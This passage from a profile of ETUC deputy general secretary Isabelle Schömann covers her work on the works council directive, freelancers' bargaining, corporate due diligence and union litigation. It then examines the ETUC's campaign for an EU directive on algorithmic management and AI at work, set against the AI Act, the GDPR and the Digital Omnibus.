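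It is fair to credit Schömann with leading the union side's work on the directive, but not with the directive itself. She was in charge of the file, argued for it under her own name and spoke for the ETUC when it succeeded. However, the ETUC's member organisations had agreed the demands, the sectoral federations worked directly with the councils, and Dennis Radtke, a German Christian Democrat, steered the revision through Parliament. In its activity report for 2019–23, the ETUC also claims results for the organisation rather than for individual secretaries.

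### Freelancers who want to bargain

Her early training in competition law proved useful on another file. EU competition law generally treats a self-employed person as a business, so ten freelance illustrators who agree on the minimum pay they will accept may be forming an illegal cartel, while employed illustrators who do the same are bargaining collectively. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice eased the problem for people who are self-employed only in name, but not for genuine freelancers who had little power over their clients.

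In September 2022 the Commission adopted guidelines for the "solo self-employed", who have no employees and rely mainly on their own labour. Those in a position comparable to that of workers may now bargain over their working conditions without breaching the EU's ban on cartels. People can qualify by earning at least half of their work income from a single client, working through digital labour platforms, or working side by side with employees doing the same job.

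For other freelancers, the Commission promised not to intervene where the client is clearly stronger, for example because it has at least ten staff or an annual turnover above €2 million. This protection is weaker because the guidelines do not bind national courts. They also don't oblige any client to negotiate.

Schömann, then still a confederal secretary, handled competition policy among other files and wrote a policy brief on the guidelines, which removed a legal obstacle that unions had complained about for years. National unions have to negotiate the agreements the guidelines allow, and many of them have few freelance members.

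### Due diligence, won and then cut back

The corporate due diligence directive requires large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and supply chains. It legally requires some of what the codes of conduct in her 2008 research had left to companies' discretion.

She campaigned for the directive in a series of articles for Social Europe. According to the summaries on her author profile, she first called for mandatory rules that involved workers, then criticised the "rearguard corporate resistance" to the directive, and finally welcomed a text ready for endorsement "after protracted battles". Governments narrowed its scope to get it through, and the EU adopted it in 2024 for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million.

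She also worked on the related issue of company reporting. EFRAG's *Isabelle Schoemann* lists her, then confederal secretary, as a member of a working group at EFRAG, which advises the Commission on reporting standards. Reporting rules require companies to disclose their effects on people and the environment, and due diligence rules require them to act on what they find. In her foreword, she described both as new opportunities for works councils to hold companies to account.

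Much of that opportunity has since disappeared. In February 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying both sets of rules, and in December Parliament and the Council agreed to limit due diligence to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. They also dropped the EU-wide civil liability rules, which would have helped victims to sue, and postponed the duties to 2029. A group with 3,000 workers and a turnover of €900 million, covered by the 2024 version, is now exempt. Its works council can still ask about conditions at a supplier, but it cannot cite an EU due diligence duty.

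The works council revision survived the same push for simplification, even though BusinessEurope opposed it on those grounds. One likely reason is that it built on a law more than thirty years old, with councils already in place and an official evaluation of the law's faults. The due diligence directive had no such record because its opponents cut it back before companies had to apply it.

### ETUCLEX

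By May 2023, Schömann's responsibilities included ETUCLEX, the ETUC's litigation network. Unions can use litigation to seek some of what they cannot win from legislators. Her 2014 brief had already addressed where a union can bring a case and what it gains by winning. Stefan Clauwaert, with whom she mapped the crisis reforms, is now the ETUC's senior legal and human rights adviser and also works on ETUCLEX, according to the staff list.

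She has also continued to argue for the European Social Charter, the treaty on which the Greek ruling was based. In another Social Europe article, she called for the political will to enforce it robustly.

The revised works council directive should give union lawyers more work. By January 2028, each government must tell the Commission how councils can bring a case to court, and it must make sure that lack of money does not stop them. A network that compares these national procedures can help a council see whether its own is unusually slow or expensive. It can also pick the cases most likely to settle a disputed point, such as when an effect on workers in a second country is more than trivial.

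## What has she done with the digitalisation and AI file?

Schömann approached digitalisation through workers' participation. In November 2020, as a confederal secretary, she wrote in Social Europe's *Shaping the future of democracy at work* that it gave employers new means of management and control, and new ways to monitor workers' behaviour and performance. She wanted unions to be able to defend workers' privacy and data protection. She also warned that companies in the digital economy were using new business models to avoid tax rules, social rules and workers' participation.

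In the article, she asked for a revised works council directive, a new EU framework for workers' participation, employee seats on company boards, and a rule that only companies practising democracy at work should get public money. She did not mention AI, and none of the four demands concerned software. Had they been met, employers who bought monitoring software would have faced stronger worker representatives, but no new limits on the software itself.

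The ETUC first called for such limits in 2022, asking for a directive on algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms were the first to use it widely, and ordinary employers have followed. About 27 per cent of EU workers now get tasks through a computer system, and almost as many have a program monitoring their performance, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Estimates of the share of companies that use at least one such system range from a quarter to 80 per cent.

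### What the AI Act does for workers, and what it leaves out

The AI Act of 2024 treats many systems used at work as high-risk, including those that select job applicants, allocate tasks or evaluate performance. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market. The employer is usually only a "deployer". *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) explains to members of the European Parliament that a deployer must inform workers before it uses a high-risk system and must ensure human oversight. The AI Act also bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

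If a call centre buys software to score every call, the Act requires the employer to tell the staff and put someone in charge of oversight, and it bans using the software to infer an agent's mood from their voice. But the Act does not require the employer to ask the staff what they think of the scoring, and it sets no limit on how many calls an agent must handle in an hour.

The ETUC's reply to a Commission consultation, adopted by its Executive Committee on 28 January 2026, lists other gaps in the Act (ETUC, 2026). Providers may assess their own systems, and labour inspectorates have no role in supervision. The ETUC attributes these gaps to the Act's origin as an internal-market law, which treats AI as a product and protects people more as citizens or consumers than as workers.

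Some of the ETUC's criticism is overstated. It wrote that the Act still allows all biometric recognition at work other than emotion recognition, but the Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer, among other things, trade union membership. The ETUC also called the protection of workers "not enforceable at all", although a company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A fairer criticism is that workers and unions have few ways to enforce the Act themselves.

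The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers part of what is missing, since it restricts decisions a computer makes alone and lets workers see their personal data. However, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can respect data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. They add that some management tools fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

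The EU already has a law close to what the ETUC wants, but only for platform work. The Platform Work Directive includes rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A courier who gets orders from an app therefore has stronger rights against the software than a warehouse worker whose scanner sets the pace. Opponents of a wider directive have to explain this difference, because the software may work in much the same way in both jobs.

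### The letter of October 2025

Schömann, by then deputy general secretary, called for a separate law in the ETUC's *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI* (2025), a letter of 13 October 2025 to members of the European Parliament. She asked them to support a report by Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). She argued that AI at work carries high risks, that workers need a say in how employers introduce it, and that common rules would put all companies on an equal footing.

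She wanted humans to oversee every AI-driven decision, and unions and employers to negotiate the rules on data collection, surveillance and the introduction of AI. She also asked for paid training, stronger enforcement of anti-discrimination law, and accountability for companies along the whole AI supply chain, which includes people who prepare data under poor conditions in the Global South and in Europe.

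The letter also condemned the Commission's decision in February 2025 to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Schömann feared that workers who operate AI systems might be held liable instead of the companies that develop them and decide how to use them. She described the proposal as meant to make employers accountable, but its purpose was broader. It would have made it easier for anyone harmed by AI to get evidence and prove a claim outside a contract. A job applicant rejected by a biased system might have benefited, but an employee suing over a dismissal would usually rely on the employment contract.

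She signed the letter, but several passages, including the one on liability, closely follow a resolution that the ETUC's Executive Committee had adopted on 4–5 March.

That resolution, the ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), is the organisation's text and covers much more than the workplace. Besides the directive and binding liability rules, the ETUC demanded:

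- fair labour standards for data labellers and content moderators
- consent and payment for creators whose work trains AI models
- reporting on AI's environmental footprint
- action against monopolies
- public investment in European AI infrastructure

Schömann's own statements concentrate on AI at work.

### What "human in control" would mean for a dismissal

The ETUC calls its main demand "human in control", or sometimes "human in command". Under this principle, workers could challenge automated decisions and have them overturned.

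Suppose a warehouse expects its packers to handle 120 parcels an hour. When one of them has averaged 105 for three weeks, the software drafts a dismissal letter. A manager approves it the same afternoon, together with thirty others. The packer had been training a new colleague, which the software does not record.

If the packer invokes the GDPR, the employer will reply that a manager took the decision. That reply has been weaker since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. The packer can also challenge the dismissal under national law, but may wait months for a judgment and may not know what data the software used.

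Under the ETUC's understanding of human control, the packer would get an explanation and could contest the decision, and the union would have access to the relevant data. Parliament later recommended that humans always make dismissal decisions, and that reviewers have the training and authority to override the system. Anyone could find out about the training by asking the team leader.

But suppose the packer was not training anyone and the target is too high. The reviewer checks the figures, finds that 105 is less than 120 and confirms the dismissal. Human review can correct a mistake in applying a rule, but it won't change a bad rule, so the workers need influence over the target before the employer starts to enforce it.

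Schömann's argument for collective rights therefore matters more than the slogan. In an ETUC statement in December 2025, she said employers must inform and consult worker representatives, and unions should be able to use social dialogue and collective bargaining to shape how AI is introduced.

### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's employment committee adopted Buła's report on 11 November 2025. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, urged MEPs to reject it in the plenary vote. They adopted it on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

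Parliament's wording was weaker than the committee's. The EPP, Buła's own group, won an amendment that removed the word "legislative", so Parliament asked the Commission only for a "proposal", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*. The ETUC nevertheless wrote in its January reply that Parliament had called for a legislative act.

The change gives the Commission an excuse to propose something softer than a law, but the rest of the text still suggests that Parliament wants one. Parliament based its request partly on Article 153(2)(b) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which provides for directives. In the annex it recommended several prohibitions, which would need legislation.

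| Issue | AI Act and GDPR | ETUC's demand | Parliament's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a system starts | Employers inform workers about high-risk systems | Risk assessment and mandatory union involvement | Consultation if the system directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time |
| Dismissal | Limits on decisions that a computer takes alone | A right to challenge and overturn automated decisions | A human always decides, and the decision is open to review |
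| Personal data | No emotion recognition, with exceptions | No processing of non-work personal or psychological data | No processing of emotional or biometric data, or of data from off-duty hours |
| Labour inspectorates | No specific role | A role in supervision | Power to monitor systems, with the staff and expertise to do it |

Parliament went further than the ETUC on biometric data, perhaps further than it intended. Its ban, read literally, would cover a fingerprint reader at the staff entrance. Parliament was more cautious about costs, and asked the Commission to assess the effects on competitiveness and small firms first. The ETUC wanted a clearer duty on companies to set up a body in which workers and management discuss AI.

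### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, while Parliament was considering new rules, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, which proposed changes to simplify the AI Act and the GDPR. The ETUC objected that the plans removed a registration requirement for some potentially high-risk systems. It also feared that companies could automate important decisions whenever they considered this necessary for a contract, which might include an employment contract.

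In early 2026, after Parliament had voted on its version of the changes to the AI Act, Schömann responded in an ETUC statement. She called the original Act "an important first step", as she had in the earlier press release *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*, but said it had done little to make employers respect workers' rights and safety standards when introducing AI. She said the Omnibus now put even the Act's few references to the workplace at risk, and that AI at work needed its own legislation within the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act. The ETUC acknowledged that Parliament had kept some important safeguards, including the duty to promote AI literacy among staff.

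The changes to the AI Act took effect at the end of July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *The European Trade Union Confederation’s position on the adoption of the Omnibus* (2026). In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Schömann's colleagues Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticised the removal of machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. They gave the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers can follow technical standards developed under the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani argued that standards can only explain how to meet legal requirements, not add protections the law lacks.

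The ETUC's staff list still lists AI under Schömann, though Esther Lynch also speaks on the subject. Lynch did so at a meeting with EU policymakers in March 2026, which the ETUC reported in *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe’s jobs*.

The machinery dispute gives Schömann's case only limited support, because a forklift's brakes have little to do with software that sets targets or selects people for dismissal. It does show how quickly lawmakers can reopen a general AI law to help industry. They could do the same to a separate directive on working conditions, as the cuts to the due diligence directive showed.

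### The case against another law

Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reported that EU employment ministers were split on the question when they discussed it on 9 March 2026. Austria welcomed the prospect of a European framework. Belgium, Sweden and Estonia opposed any new initiative that lacked a solid justification. Belgium preferred the International Labour Organization's existing framework to more European legislation, Sweden wanted more attention to the rules already in force, and Estonia asked the Commission to study the effects of the Platform Work Directive first. Germany pointed out that the AI Act already has clauses on employment.

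BusinessEurope's objections are more general. According to Pape, it thinks job quality in Europe is generally good and warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine social dialogue.

Estonia had a point, because governments had not yet finished writing the Platform Work Directive into national law and nobody could say how well its rules on software worked. The AI Act did not yet fully apply when Parliament voted in December. A firm with 60 employees that buys scheduling software may already have to study the AI Act, the GDPR and national labour law, and a badly drafted directive would add a fourth set of rules that partly repeats the others.

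Opponents can even use one of the ETUC's own arguments. The ETUC holds that introducing AI systems in employment is a substantial change in work organisation under the 2002 directive on information and consultation, which Schömann studied at the ETUI. If so, many employers already have to consult their workers about it. But the directive does not mention algorithms, so employers can dispute this in each case, and it exempts small businesses. Parliament's solution was to state the duty expressly for systems that directly affect matters such as pay or working time, which would settle the point without creating much new law.

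The first of Schömann's two replies to the sceptics in her 2026 statement was that the Commission's own data showed "huge public support" for rules to protect workers from the risks of AI. In the Eurobarometer survey that the ETUC cites, 77 per cent wanted worker representatives involved in the design and use of workplace technology. This answers politicians who doubt that voters care, but a poll cannot establish whether existing law is adequate. A more useful finding is that only 18 per cent of those in work said their employer had explained its use of digital technology in detail.

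Her second reply was that workers are more likely to report good effects from AI if their employer has consulted them through their union. Something else could explain this link, as with her claim that participation makes companies more productive. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in which consultation improved job quality while preserving productivity gains. That is better evidence, though it comes from only three German firms.

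The ETUC's examples of harm in its January reply are less convincing. It described four cases from ETUI research: an algorithm for British exam grades, Dutch software for detecting benefit fraud, a French system for finding undeclared swimming pools and a Serbian welfare register. None involved an employer using software to manage its staff, although the French authorities largely excluded professional surveyors from the design of their system. The Dutch case is still a serious warning about human oversight. The tax authority wrongly accused around 26,000 parents of fraud, and its officials treated the software's results as decisive despite warnings.

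### Waiting for the Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission (2025) held a first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act from 4 December 2025 to 29 January 2026. Twelve trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations replied. The second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September, and one of its five subjects was algorithmic management and AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

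After the second round, unions and employers could choose to negotiate their own agreement. The ETUC has reason to be wary of that route, because it spent 13 months in 2022 and 2023 negotiating on telework and the right to disconnect, and the employers' organisations withdrew at the final stage. However, employers in central government have joined unions in asking the EU to make their agreement on digitalisation binding.

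Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November 2026 that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission had not published it as of 5 December. The Commission president's official instructions to Mînzatu had mentioned only "possible legislation" on AI in the workplace.
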